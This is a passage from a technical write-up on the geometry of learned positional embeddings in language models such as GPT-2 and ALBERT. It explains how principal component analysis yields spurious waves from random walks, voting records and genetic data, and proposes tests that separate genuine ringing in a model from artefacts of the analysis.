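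In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied PCA to GPT-2 small's position vectors, leaving out position 0. Three components hold 90% of the variance, and the vectors form a helix in those components. Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL, which has a weaker one. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops, and three components hold less of the variance in those models. In OpenAI's models, the first 100 or so positions partly use other directions, and leaving out those positions makes the helix much cleaner.

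The helix doesn't require a deep network. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes one in a network with only two attention layers. The inner product between two position embeddings falls as the positions move apart, then begins to oscillate.

### Which models oscillate

In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) compared model families by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of positions the same distance apart. Meta trained OPT on general text and Galactica on academic papers.

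| Family | Periodic, as in GPT-2 | Closer to a plain decrease, or irregular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all sizes | none |
| OPT | 350M | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B |
| Galactica | 125M, 1.3B | 6.7B |

The oscillation depends on training data as well as model size. CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code, and its 110M version oscillates differently from GPT-2 small. Its 1.5B version differs from both the smaller CodeParrot and the GPT-2 of the same size. Luo and Love also studied copies of GPT-2 small trained on neuroscience articles. The similarity between these models' position embeddings falls weakly over about 450 tokens, dips below zero and returns to zero, whether the training text ran forwards, backwards or in scrambled order.

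Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained another small model, with 89 million parameters and 256 positions, on simple children's stories. The similarity between its position embeddings decreases as the positions get farther apart, and Halvdansson reports no oscillation.

### Few dimensions, but not always the slowest waves

About 30 of the 768 available directions capture GPT-2 small's position matrix very well. Wennberg and Henter found that position vectors are similarly concentrated in a few directions in twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT. In ALBERT base v2, ten components account for nearly all the variance of the 512 position vectors, but only 21% of the variance of the word vectors. In BERT base uncased, ten components account for 62% of the variance of the position vectors and 12% for the word vectors.

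The similarity matrices are also roughly Toeplitz, meaning that the inner product of two position embeddings depends mostly on the lag between them. In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) measured how much of the variance in these inner products the lag alone explains. The share was higher in the second version of ALBERT, which was trained longer, than in the first. ALBERT's leading components look like pairs of sine and cosine waves, as expected for a roughly Toeplitz matrix.

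ALBERT-base has learned frequencies that peak at about 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions, whereas truncating a band of positive similarities would keep the slowest waves. If these four frequencies had equal weight, similarity would fall to 0.39 at lag 5, rise to 0.63 at lag 10 and reach −0.46 at lag 47. No truncation of a simple band produces such a curve. The code works more like the digits of a number, in which slow waves give the rough position and fast waves the exact one. Wennberg and Henter make a similar comparison with binary numbers.

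### Position inside the layers

The added vectors only describe the input to the first layer. To follow position further, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each residual-stream vector into four parts:

h = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid.

Here μ is the overall mean, and pos_t is the average over many texts at position t, minus μ. The third part, ctx_c, is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ, and the last part is the remainder. The position part is the same kind of average as the mean vectors for character counts. Song and Zhong used 6,400 text samples and dropped the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the results.

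The table gives their results for web text. The estimated rank is the number of components that stand out from noise, averaged over layers. The relative size compares the position part with the whole vector after subtracting μ. The last two columns give the share of the position part's variance in its largest component, calculated from the stable ranks they report. Their stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component, unlike the ratio used earlier for banded matrices.

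| Model | How it encodes position | Estimated rank | Relative size | Largest component, layer 0 | Largest component, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | added vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 49% | 45–67% |
| BERT | added vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 11% | 13–47% |
| BLOOM | penalty on distance | 10.2 | 0.30 | 12% | 75–100% |
| Llama 2 | rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 | 2% | 69–100% |

In GPT-2, the position part forms a smooth spiral through most of the network. Each layer adds its output to the previous vector, but Song and Zhong conclude that this can't explain the consistent shape, because the vectors grow about elevenfold in the first layer and their cosine similarity with the original ones drops almost to zero. In the last few layers, the position part shrinks and can collapse into fewer dimensions.

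They link the low rank to smoothness with a theorem. Let G be the matrix of cosine similarities between T position vectors that sum to zero. Reflect G at its edges, as the cosine transform does, and let D_m measure how sharply the reflected matrix changes, using m differences along the rows and m along the columns. Then some combination of the k slowest waves approximates G with an error of at most

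6 D_m / (8k)^m,

where the error is the largest eigenvalue of the difference, in absolute value, divided by T. Doubling k therefore divides the bound by 2^m, so smoother matrices need fewer waves.

The bound is loose. For positions that go once around a flat circle, D_1 is about 39, so the bound with m = 1 is about 30/k. The actual error can't exceed 0.5 even with no waves, so the bound is uninformative until k reaches 60, even though the code has only two dimensions. The theorem also runs in the opposite direction to truncation, since it derives low rank from a smooth similarity matrix rather than slow waves from low rank. Neither the theorem nor the rank estimates predict sidelobes.

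The smoothness of learned position embeddings depends on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer to add numbers of up to ten digits, and its similarity matrix was broken into blocks with abrupt edges. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for about 50% of the matrix's sum of squares, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2. Neighbouring characters in an addition problem, such as a digit and a plus sign, can have quite different roles. In ordinary text, shifting a sentence by one token changes little, so neighbouring positions can have similar vectors.

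### Comparing the helix with a truncated band

To compare GPT-2's helix with truncation, we need to know how often it turns. We can roughly estimate this for 512 positions from the Fourier figures in Song and Zhong. Waves with up to half a cycle account for 39% of the sum of squares, and waves with up to one and a half cycles account for 95%. (This counts the half-cycle wave as the first, since subtracting the mean removes the constant.) One turn around a flat circle would give 26% and 98%. Half a turn would already put 97% in waves with up to half a cycle, and one and a half turns would put almost nothing there. GPT-2's vectors therefore turn about once in 512 positions, or about twice in 1,024 if the pace stays the same.

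The table compares a helix that has a radius of 1 and makes two turns while rising by 2 in total with a code made of equal amounts of the three slowest non-constant waves. Both have three dimensions. For each, the table shows the similarity between the middle position and later ones.

| Lag | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix with two turns | 1 | 0 | −0.89 | 0 | 0.71 |
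| Three slowest waves | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The helix produces a very tall ring here, while the three slowest waves produce none. A truncated narrow band that keeps the constant and the next four or five waves can also have positive similarity at lag 512, but the similarity stays below 0.15. Luo and Love describe GPT-2's oscillations as exaggerated, which fits the helix better, but they don't report heights.

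The number of rings also has a different cause in the two codes. In a truncated band, each additional frequency adds another swing. A helix has one dominant frequency, and its number of rings depends on how many times it turns. GPT-2 therefore has more rings than a truncated band with the same number of dominant frequencies would. Truncation could still produce the helix if a faster wave were dominant in the target, as can happen when the target has negative similarities, but then the ringing would already be in the target.

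GPT-2 may not need a narrow band in these vectors. Replacing its position vectors with averages over groups of ten neighbouring positions hardly changes its output. Each token can only attend to earlier ones, and this restriction gives later layers another source of information about the order of nearby tokens.

### Why larger models might lose the oscillation

Larger models have longer residual-stream vectors, and truncated codes with more dimensions have shallower troughs. This could explain why the oscillation weakens in Galactica at 6.7B. However, the smallest OPT model also lacks GPT-2's regular pattern, while every size of GPT-2 has it. GPT-2 small's position code also barely uses most of the model's 768 dimensions, so the length of the residual stream can't be what limits the code to three main components.

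The effect of truncation depends on how many dimensions the position vectors actually use, with more ringing expected when they use fewer. BERT and GPT-2 fit this pattern. The largest component holds 11% of the variance in BERT's input layer and 49% in GPT-2's, and only GPT-2 has regular rings. But the two models were also trained on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

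Luo and Love report no eigenvalues for OPT or Galactica. If the larger models spread position over more waves, milder truncation would explain their weaker rings. If they use equally few dimensions, the target may be wider, or the faster waves may have smaller weights, as with a taper. Averaging over all pairs of positions at the same distance could also blur rings whose spacing changes along the input, so the full similarity matrices are more informative than the averaged curves.

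### Constant length and easy shifts

The rescaling before each attention layer, called layer normalisation, could favour position vectors of equal length. If E is a token's vector and P its position vector, the token's contribution after rescaling is proportional to

E / |E + P|.

Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, notes that token vectors E and position vectors P in GPT-2 are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.15. The denominator is therefore about √(|E|² + |P|²). If |P| is the same at every position, the strength of a token's contribution doesn't depend on its position. Gibson found that |P| is fairly stable after the first 100 positions in three sizes of GPT-2.

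Equal lengths rule out a straight line that starts near the origin, but they don't require ringing. Embeddings spread over half a turn of a circle also have equal lengths, and similarity falls steadily along the arc. The drawback is again that neighbours are close together. With 1,024 positions, they are 0.18 degrees apart on half a turn and 0.70 degrees apart on two turns. A commenter on Yedidia's post argued more generally that a long curve confined near the origin must curl up. This explanation is compatible with truncation, since in both cases the curve has little room, but it doesn't require the slowest waves to come first.

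In a truncated code built from cosine waves on a line, the vectors are longer at both ends than in the middle. In the two-layer model, the lengths of the position vectors start high, fall and then stay roughly constant. Because the vectors are longer only at the start, the extra length is more likely to come from training than from truncation.

Other commenters on the helix suggested that it makes it easy to shift from one position to another. An attention head that looks back a fixed number of tokens can use the same rotation at every position, much as Haiku's heads do for character counts. The original transformer used fixed sine and cosine position vectors for the same reason. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains that the vector for a position k steps later is a linear function of the current one.

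One reply pointed out that adding a constant vector also produces the same shift everywhere on a straight line, so ease of shifting explains a helix only when combined with some limit on length. Ease of shifting accounts for ALBERT better than truncation does, because rotation shifts waves of any frequency, including those with 15 or 49 turns.

### Position in current models

Most current language models have no position vectors to plot. A basic drawback of learned ones, according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, is that they can't extend to inputs longer than those in training. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The positional effect on their inner product therefore depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The designer fixes the rotation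 speeds, so the model doesn't learn any oscillation in the rotations themselves.

Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M use rotary encoding, so they have no position matrix to compare with GPT-2's. A commenter on Yedidia's post wrote that their position embeddings seemed to use every dimension, while GPT-2's used three, but agreed that the plots probably showed the fixed rotations.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* finds that nearby tokens get more similar vectors than distant ones inside a transformer with no position encoding, and that this can happen before any training. Restricting each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens is enough to make the vectors depend on position.

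Llama 2 provides direct evidence from a model with rotary position embeddings. At its input, the average vectors for each position are small and spread over many directions, as expected when the token embeddings contain no position information. From the next layer on, Song and Zhong find a smooth curve with an estimated rank of about 8 to 11. But one component accounts for nearly all the variance in most layers, so the curve may be little more than a drift along one axis. A few positions with unusually long vectors could also make one component dominate. Song and Zhong plot similarity matrices for Llama 2 but don't test them for sidelobes.

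The clearest curves in rotary models represent positions that the model must compute from the text, such as the character count that forms a helix in Llama 3.1 8B. Gibson expects similar codes for the number of the current sentence or paragraph, and argues that they should have constant length for the same reason GPT-2's position vectors do. Gibson reports no measurements of these codes.

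## How principal component analysis produces waves from data that have none

The rippled curve of character counts in Haiku and the helices in Llama and GPT-2 all come from PCA plots. PCA returns waves for almost any set of vectors that has an order and changes gradually along it, whether or not the source of the data oscillates. If the similarity between two vectors depends mainly on how far apart they are in the order, the similarity matrix is roughly Toeplitz, so its eigenvectors are close to sines and cosines. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a general version of this result for physical systems on a regular grid with the same statistics everywhere.

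### A random walk, step by step

In a random walk, every step is independent of the steps before it, so the path has no period. We can start with a walk of two steps, each one unit long. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The start, middle and end of the walk therefore form a right-angled triangle with sides of 1, 1 and 1.41. The first principal component runs parallel to the longest side, and the second is perpendicular to it:

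| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Second component | −0.24 | 0.47 | −0.24 |

The second component rises and then returns to its starting value, although the walk never turns back. The end is still farther from the start than the middle is. The start and end have the same second coordinate only because they lie on a line parallel to the first component.

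In a longer walk, the squared distance between two positions equals the number of steps between them. The table of squared distances is therefore Toeplitz, and subtracting the mean turns it into a matrix whose eigenvectors are the cosines of the path graph. For a walk of n steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give the k-th component at step t as

√(2λ_k/n) cos(πkt/n), where λ_k ≈ n²/(π²k²).

The k-th component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The table applies these formulas to a walk of 1,000 steps, with distances in units of one step:

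| Component | Cycles | Largest value | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 14.2 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.1 | 15% | 76% |
| 3 | 1½ | 4.7 | 7% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 4% | 87% |
| 5 | 2½ | 2.8 | 2% | 89% |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 91% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated such a walk in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the simulated curves generally differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. The steps don't have to be equally likely in all directions, as long as they vary in many more dimensions than the walk has steps. hardmath123 provides a short Python program for a walk of 200 steps in 1,024 dimensions.

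If we plot the second component against the first, the walk traces a parabolic arc, because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. The second and third components give a curve that crosses itself once, forming a loop. The curve for the third and fourth crosses itself three times, and the curve for the fourth and fifth crosses itself six times. All of these are Lissajous curves.

### What a reader might conclude from the plot

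Someone who didn't know the data came from a random walk could easily misread the arc. The first component looks like steady progress, and the second looks like a separate process that peaks halfway and then fades. The loops suggest the system returns to earlier states, but steps 167 and 833, for instance, are 26 units apart in the full space even though they fall on the same point in the plane of the second and third components.

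The plot also makes the walk look smooth and simple. Three components account for 83% of the variance, yet every step goes in a new direction. No step moves the walk more than 0.045 units along the first component, and almost all of each step lies outside the plotted plane. Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the mistake, because another long walk traces nearly the same curve.

*The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a mistake with a neural network's activations. The writer had applied PCA to the activations at successive layers and concluded that one behaviour developed with depth while another peaked in the middle layers and returned to baseline. A later experiment with a random walk showed that PCA could produce this pattern even without two separate behaviours. A transformer is quite similar to a random walk here, because each layer adds a vector to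 the residual stream, much as each step adds to the walk's position.

Researchers have used similar plots to study training by recording a network's parameters at many steps and applying PCA to the path. Most of the variance often lies in the first two components, but a random walk also puts 76% of its variance there, so this pattern does not by itself show that training follows a simple route through a nearly flat region. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the curves from training ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, looked almost the same as those of a random walk, except that the first component held more variance. They interpret this excess as a sign that the parameters drift in a consistent direction, so the difference from a random walk is more informative than the curves themselves.

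The waves become hard to see if the similarity between data points fades too quickly as they get further apart. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated walks in which each step pulls the position back towards the origin by a fraction α of its distance. With 1,000 steps, the curves were almost identical to those of a free walk when α was 0.0001, but unrecognisable when α was 0.1. At the higher value, similarity fades over about ten steps, so many of the leading eigenvalues are nearly equal and sampling noise can mix their waves.

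### Smooth signals and shifted signals

Neuroscientists often record many signals over time and use PCA to find patterns they share. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) showed that the components can oscillate even when the signals don't. Smoothness is one cause. If a signal's value at one moment resembles its value at the next, the covariance between two moments falls with the time between them, and the components are waves. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) note that researchers had already found Fourier components in smooth images in the early 1990s.

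The other cause is small shifts in time. Suppose every recording contains the same single bump f(t), but the bump arrives slightly early or late. If the shift δ is small, the recording is approximately

f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δ f′(t) + ½δ² f″(t).

Subtracting the average removes most of the f(t) term. The first component is then close to f′(t), which is positive on one side of the bump and negative on the other, and the second is close to f″(t), which changes sign twice. Together they look like the start of a series of waves. If the bump is Gaussian and the standard deviation of its arrival time is one-fifth that of the bump itself, the first component holds about 97% of the variance and the second about 3%.

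With larger shifts, PCA can produce complete waves even from random numbers. Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random values, repeated each one five times to make a list of 250 numbers, and generated 1,000 copies, each rotated by a random amount. PCA of the copies gave sines and cosines because every rotation was equally likely, so the expected covariance between two places in the list depended only on their distance around the circle.

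Very different data can therefore have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording show three sets of points in a plane that have identical components: a single Gaussian cloud, several overlapping clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. They also warn that many different time series share similar low frequencies, which makes it hard to attribute a specific meaning to a component.

### Horseshoes in roll-call votes

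The arc is usually called the horseshoe effect, though psychologists call it the Guttman effect. David Kendall came across it in 1970 while using similarities between archaeological finds to put them in order. Ecologists often see it when the mix of species changes gradually along a slope or with distance from water.

In *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed 669 roll calls from the 2005 US House of Representatives, using the 401 members who had voted in at least 90% of them. For each pair of members, they calculated the proportion d of votes on which the two disagreed and converted it to a dissimilarity of 1 − e^(−d). They then applied multidimensional scaling, which does the same calculation as PCA but starts from a table of distances. In three dimensions, the members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

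Diaconis and colleagues show that a single political issue can produce the bend in each horseshoe, so the bend need not reflect a second issue on which the two wings of a party agree with each other against its centre. In their model, members are evenly spaced on a political scale from 0 to 1, and each bill has a randomly chosen cut-point. Members on one side of the cut-point vote yes, and those on the other side vote no. Two members disagree on a bill only if its cut-point lies between them, so the proportion of bills on which they disagree approaches their distance on the scale as the number of bills grows.

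In this model, the members' voting records form a path much like a random walk. Neighbouring members on the scale vote differently only on bills whose cut-points lie between them. Each bill's cut-point lies between just one pair of neighbours, so steps between different pairs involve different bills and are at right angles. PCA of the voting records therefore gives an arc, even though the members differ along only one dimension.

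Diaconis and colleagues trace the horseshoes to data in which only the short distances are reliable. They used the exponential because disagreement measures the distance between two members more accurately when they vote alike than when they differ widely. For members at 0, ½ and 1 on the scale, the dissimilarity is 0.39 between the middle member and each of the others, and 0.63 between the outer two. On a straight line, the outer two would be 0.79 apart, so the line has to bend. With the exact distances of ½, ½ and 1, scaling would return a straight line.

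The bend has another cause besides the exponential. In their proofs, Diaconis and colleagues use the dissimilarities where the method expects squared distances, which shortens long distances further relative to short ones. They note that the waves are similar without the exponential. In both versions, a long distance is shorter than the sum of the short distances along the way, just as a random walk ends closer to its start than the total length of its steps.

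For a single party, the first two waves are sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is the position on the scale. The sine completes slightly more than half a cycle, so it turns back near both ends. This places the roughly 7% of members nearest each end of the scale slightly inside the tips of the curve and turns the arc into a horseshoe. The most extreme members are not quite at the tips in the real votes either.

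The two-party model assigns a dissimilarity of 1 to every pair of members from different parties. The first component then separates the parties, and each of the next two orders the members of one party. The model predicts equal eigenvalues for the second and third components, and the measured values are close, at 0.0076 and 0.0063. The first eigenvalue is 17 times the second in the data but about 5 times the second in the model, so the parties were further apart, relative to their internal differences, than in the model.

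Horseshoes don't depend on even spacing. Diaconis and colleagues report that the matrix in their analysis is totally positive, a result they credit partly to follow-up work by Jan de Leeuw. Its first eigenvector can then be taken to rise steadily and its second to have a single peak, as expected from the theorem of Gantmacher and Krein. Plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe.

### Maps of genes

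In population genetics, similar waves influenced accounts of human history for decades. Starting in 1978, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to the frequencies of gene variants in many populations and drew each component as a map. They interpreted the gradients and waves in these maps as traces of specific migrations, such as the spread of early farmers across Europe.

Novembre and Stephens examined what PCA maps look like when no special migration has taken place in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008). They simulated a 31 by 31 grid of populations in which neighbours exchanged migrants at the same constant rate everywhere. They then sampled a 15 by 15 grid of populations, simulated 500 places in the genome and applied PCA. In ten independent runs, the first map always showed a gradient across the habitat, and the second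 showed a gradient at right angles to it. The third was usually a saddle and the fourth a mound or a bowl.

These shapes are waves in two dimensions. The saddle is the product of a half-cycle wave in each direction, so two opposite corners are high and the other two are low. The mound or bowl is the sum of a full-cycle wave in each direction. The published maps of human genes resemble these shapes, so the maps don't necessarily reflect particular migrations. The migrations may still have happened, but support for them has to come from other evidence.

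Matching maps are also weak evidence that two species or two regions share a history. In four of the ten runs, the first gradient ran between north-west and south-east, although the simulated histories were independent. About 10 of the 45 pairs of runs had roughly the same first and second maps.

A single process can produce many statistically significant components. When Novembre and Stephens simulated 50 individuals from a line of 100 populations, a standard test found 12 significant components out of a possible 49, all of which came from the exchange of migrants between neighbouring populations.

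Principal component analysis also produces a horseshoe from real genetic data on the greenish warbler, a bird that lives in a ring around the Tibetan Plateau. The eastern and western populations overlap in Siberia but don't interbreed there, so genetically the ring is a line with two ends. The first component followed a bird's position along this line, and the second followed its distance from the middle. A straight habitat would give the same shape, so the horseshoe doesn't reflect the shape of the ring. The third component had no clear relation to geography, probably because the data covered only 62 genetic markers.

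Frichot, Schoville and colleagues later tried to remove the effect. Their 2012 paper, *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, combined PCA with a statistical model of how similarity falls with distance, so that the similarity between neighbouring populations would not distort the maps.

### What the waves describe correctly

In all of these results, the components accurately summarize the similarities in the data. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, shows that for genetic data we can calculate the positions of samples in a PCA plot from the average time since each pair of genomes shared an ancestor. Different histories with the same average times therefore give the same expected plot, so the plot can describe relatedness correctly without identifying which history took place.

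The order that PCA recovers can also be real. Diaconis and colleagues compared the order of House members along the horseshoes with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group, and by the magazine *National Journal*. The order mostly agreed with both. Some disagreements were informative. For example, two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, each took the ADA's preferred position on 3 of its 20 selected votes, but never on the same vote. PCA-style scaling placed them 125 ranks apart because it compares individual votes instead of totals.

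A wavy component is therefore good evidence that data have an order and change gradually along it, but it doesn't show that anything in the source oscillates. The same is true for neural networks, although if a component of the count averages is a cosine, the averages do vary as a cosine in that direction, because PCA only subtracts the mean and rotates the vectors. But a network that computes sines and cosines, a truncated band, and an ordinary smooth path through many dimensions can all have similar leading components.

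The share of variance in the leading components doesn't settle the question either. The first six components capture 91% of the variance in a random walk and 95% in Haiku's count averages. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that momentum, which makes each step resemble the previous one, moves more of a finite walk's variance into the leading components, so a walk with momentum could match Haiku's figure.

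Similarities in the full space are harder to explain this way, because a random walk's similarities show almost no ringing even though every component ripples. Before we subtract the mean, the cosine similarity between an earlier step s and a later step t is √(s/t), which is never negative. After we subtract it, similarity to the midpoint falls steadily from 1 to −0.25 at either end. Similarity to the start falls to −0.61 about three-quarters of the way along, then rises only to −0.50 by the end. A random walk therefore doesn't produce stripes beside the diagonal like those in Haiku's similarity matrices.

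## Tests that separate ringing in a model from ringing made by the analysis

A random walk produces wavy principal components but no stripes beside the diagonal of its similarity matrix, so a similarity matrix is better evidence of ringing than a PCA plot. But to compute the matrix, researchers must choose which directions to keep, whether to subtract a mean, which counts to include, and whether to compare averages, probes or dictionary features. Some of these choices can create or deepen sidelobes. Even sidelobes that are present in the model may not affect its predictions, and only interventions can determine whether they do.

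### Similarity before any projection

Projecting vectors onto their leading principal components before comparing them is itself a truncation. The triangular band's similarities are never negative in its full space, but they fall as low as −0.24 when we keep only five dimensions. If a researcher projected the vectors only to draw the plot, the ringing would come from the projection, not the model. Computing the similarities in the full residual stream avoids this.

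Gurnee and colleagues describe their heatmaps as cosine similarities of the average vectors, probe vectors and decoder vectors, and mention no projection. Projecting the averages onto six components would have made little difference, because those components hold 95% of the variance. If the other 5% is spread evenly over the counts, leaving it out changes a similarity between −0.4 and 0.4 by at most 0.07. For the probe vectors, six components hold only 82% of the variance, and the same calculation gives a change of up to 0.25.

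Similarities measured in the full residual stream can also miss ringing that matters. An attention head projects the stream through its own learned matrices, which can amplify some directions and discard others. Because this projection is part of the model, any ringing it produces comes from the model rather than the analysis.

### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the mean vector, or centring, forces some similarities to be negative. If m is the mean of n vectors, the inner products of v_i − m with all the centred vectors add up to

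(v_i − m) · Σ (v_j − m) = 0,

because the centred vectors themselves add up to zero. The inner product of v_i − m with itself is positive, so at least one of the others must be negative. Dividing by the vectors' lengths to get cosines doesn't change any signs.

The similarity need not become positive again at larger lags. On a circle, centring subtracts the average similarity from every inner product. This average is the squared length of the mean vector, so it is never negative, and centring cannot raise a positive ring. The table shows this for four codes, each representing 150 values on a circle. "Return" is the highest similarity beyond the first trough.

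| Code | Lowest, original | Return, original | Lowest, centred | Return, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band of seven slots | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Five dimensions, Fejér weights | 0 | 0.11 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Five dimensions, equal weights | −0.25 | 0.20 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Seven dimensions, equal weights | −0.23 | 0.16 | −0.44 | 0.02 |

A trough of −0.5 in centred vectors is weak evidence of ringing, because the Fejér code also has one after centring, even though its original similarities are never negative. A positive ring that remains after centring is stronger evidence.

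On a line, centring can create a faint positive inner product between counts whose original vectors are orthogonal. The centred inner product of counts i and j is s_ij − r_i − r_j + r, where s_ij is their similarity before centring, r_i is the average similarity of count i to all counts, and r is the overall average. If the band of similar counts widens as the count grows, low counts resemble few others and have low averages. If two orthogonal low counts each have an average of 0.02 and the overall average is 0.08, their centred inner product is +0.04. Very faint positive stripes among low counts are therefore weak evidence of ringing in the model.

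It is unclear whether Gurnee and colleagues centred the average vectors before plotting their similarities, because they mention centring only in a later analysis that combines characters remaining with the length of the next word. Centring can't easily explain why the similarities become positive again at larger lags. If the plotted averages are centred, a bright positive stripe in the middle of the range would exceed what simple truncation predicts, because the similarity from six equally weighted waves returns only to 0.02. The faster waves would then need more weight than the slowest one. Publishing numerical values for both the centred and uncentred versions would settle this.

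Centring the probe vectors hardly matters, because fitting the classifier already centres them. Adding one fixed vector to all 150 probes changes every score for a token by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same. Each training step changes the probes by amounts that sum to zero, so if the probes start at zero, their mean stays at zero. A penalty on long vectors also brings the mean to zero.

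### Changing the range of counts

Several open models appear to have a count code with a definite period. Sinii and Balagansky averaged the vectors for each count, plotted the first two principal components and measured the angle of each point around the centre. They then fitted a straight line to angle against count, and its slope determines the number of characters per turn.

| Model | Characters per turn | R² of the line | Steps that turn the same way |
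|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 154.7 | 0.983 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 154.2 | 0.977 | 97.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 155.1 | 0.930 | 80.0% |
| GPT-2 | 177.1 | 0.894 | 57.7% |

The period agrees to within one character across three models from different companies. But all the text was wrapped at 150 characters, and Sinii and Balagansky point out that the period matches this length. Todd and colleagues found a period of 154.77 characters for Llama, also with text wrapped at 150, so their result doesn't show whether the period comes from the model or from the wrapping.

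The same fit gives similar numbers for a smooth path with no rotation. For a random walk of 150 steps, the first two components form an arc, and the angle around its centre advances enough to give a period of about 184 with an R² of 0.98. A walk of 300 steps gives a period of about 368. A high R² is therefore not evidence of a real rotation. In GPT-2, the line still explains 89% of the variance in the angle even though barely more than half of the steps turn in the same direction.

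One check is to change the range analysed and see whether the fitted period changes with it. Shortening the range is less informative than extending it, because centring moves the middle of the plot. If a code goes around a flat circle every 155 characters and we analyse only half a turn, the fit gives a period of about 97 characters, even though the code is the same. Extending the range avoids this problem, since a true rotation would go around again.

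Todd and colleagues fitted three directions to counts from 20 to 150, two for the rotation and one for the steady climb. In these directions, a helix with a period of 155 explained 69% of the variance of single tokens. When they extended the range to 300, the helix explained only 18%, because the curve did not turn a second time. The curve therefore does not keep rotating with a period of 155 along the line, at least in these three directions. The model may also represent counts above 150 poorly, since it makes larger errors on wide lines.

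A period that changes with the range doesn't prove that the structure is an artefact. In the theory that Karkada and colleagues developed for historical years, the similarity between years is real, but the periods of the waves that describe it still depend on the range. If similarity decays over 40 years, the slowest wave has a period of about 390 years when we analyse 320 years and about 720 when we analyse 640. The similarity between any two years is the same in both analyses.

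Uncentred cosine similarities avoid the problem, because the similarity between counts 40 and 80 doesn't depend on which other counts we include. The best version of the range test would therefore track the lag of the sidelobes instead of the period of a component. In Haiku, one could compute the average vectors separately for narrow and wide lines and compare the sidelobe lags in their uncentred similarities.

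### Averages, probes and dictionaries

Averaging can make a code look lower-dimensional than it is. Suppose a model's estimate of the count is off by about 5 characters, roughly the error of the Haiku probes. The average vector for count 42 then mixes the code vectors for counts from about 37 to 47. This mixing weakens fast waves more than slow ones, as a taper does. For the triangular band on a circle, it raises the share of variance in the first six components from 40% to 74%.

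This blur can't create ringing, though. The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products between their members, so it can be negative only if some of those inner products are negative. Averaging over tokens could therefore explain part of the low dimension of Haiku's averages, but not their negative similarities.

Probes are a bigger problem because they can add ringing. The five-dimensional code with Fejér weights has similarities that are never negative. A linear probe fitted to this code by least squares for each count, with a target of 1 at that count and 0 elsewhere, amplifies the weak, fast waves that distinguish neighbouring counts, which undoes the taper. The probes' responses then follow the equal-weight curve, falling to −0.25 and rising back to 0.20. The cosine similarities between the probe vectors ring even more, falling to −0.52 and rising back to 0.40.

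Ringing in probes shows that a code has few dimensions, but not that the similarities between the code's own vectors ring. Gurnee and colleagues used logistic regression instead of least squares, but it also favours probes that score low at counts near their own, so the effect is probably similar. Regularisation, which penalises long probe vectors, counteracts this effect by suppressing directions with little variance. This lowers the probes' effective rank but also makes their responses more like the original similarities.

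The growth of the rings from layer to layer in Haiku needs rechecking because the published cross-sections come from probes. Noise affects a least-squares fit much as regularisation does. Without noise, the probe similarities for the Fejér code fall to half height at about lag 16 and have a trough of −0.52. If the noise in every direction is as strong as the code's constant coordinate, they fall to half height at about lag 20 and the trough is −0.18. A model that became less noisy from one layer to the next would therefore show a narrower peak and stronger rings, even if the similarities between its average vectors stayed the same. Cross-sections of the average vectors at each layer would distinguish a drop in noise from a change in the code.

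A sparse dictionary can also drop some of a code's finer structure, which would be a truncation made by the analysis. Anything rebuilt from ten decoder vectors has a rank of at most ten, even if the original code has a higher rank. Sinii and Balagansky checked how much their selected features leave out by projecting the average vectors onto the features' span. In Llama and Gemma 2, the projected curve nearly coincided with the original in the first five principal components, but in Llama the match was weaker in the sixth. The gaps were larger in GPT-2.

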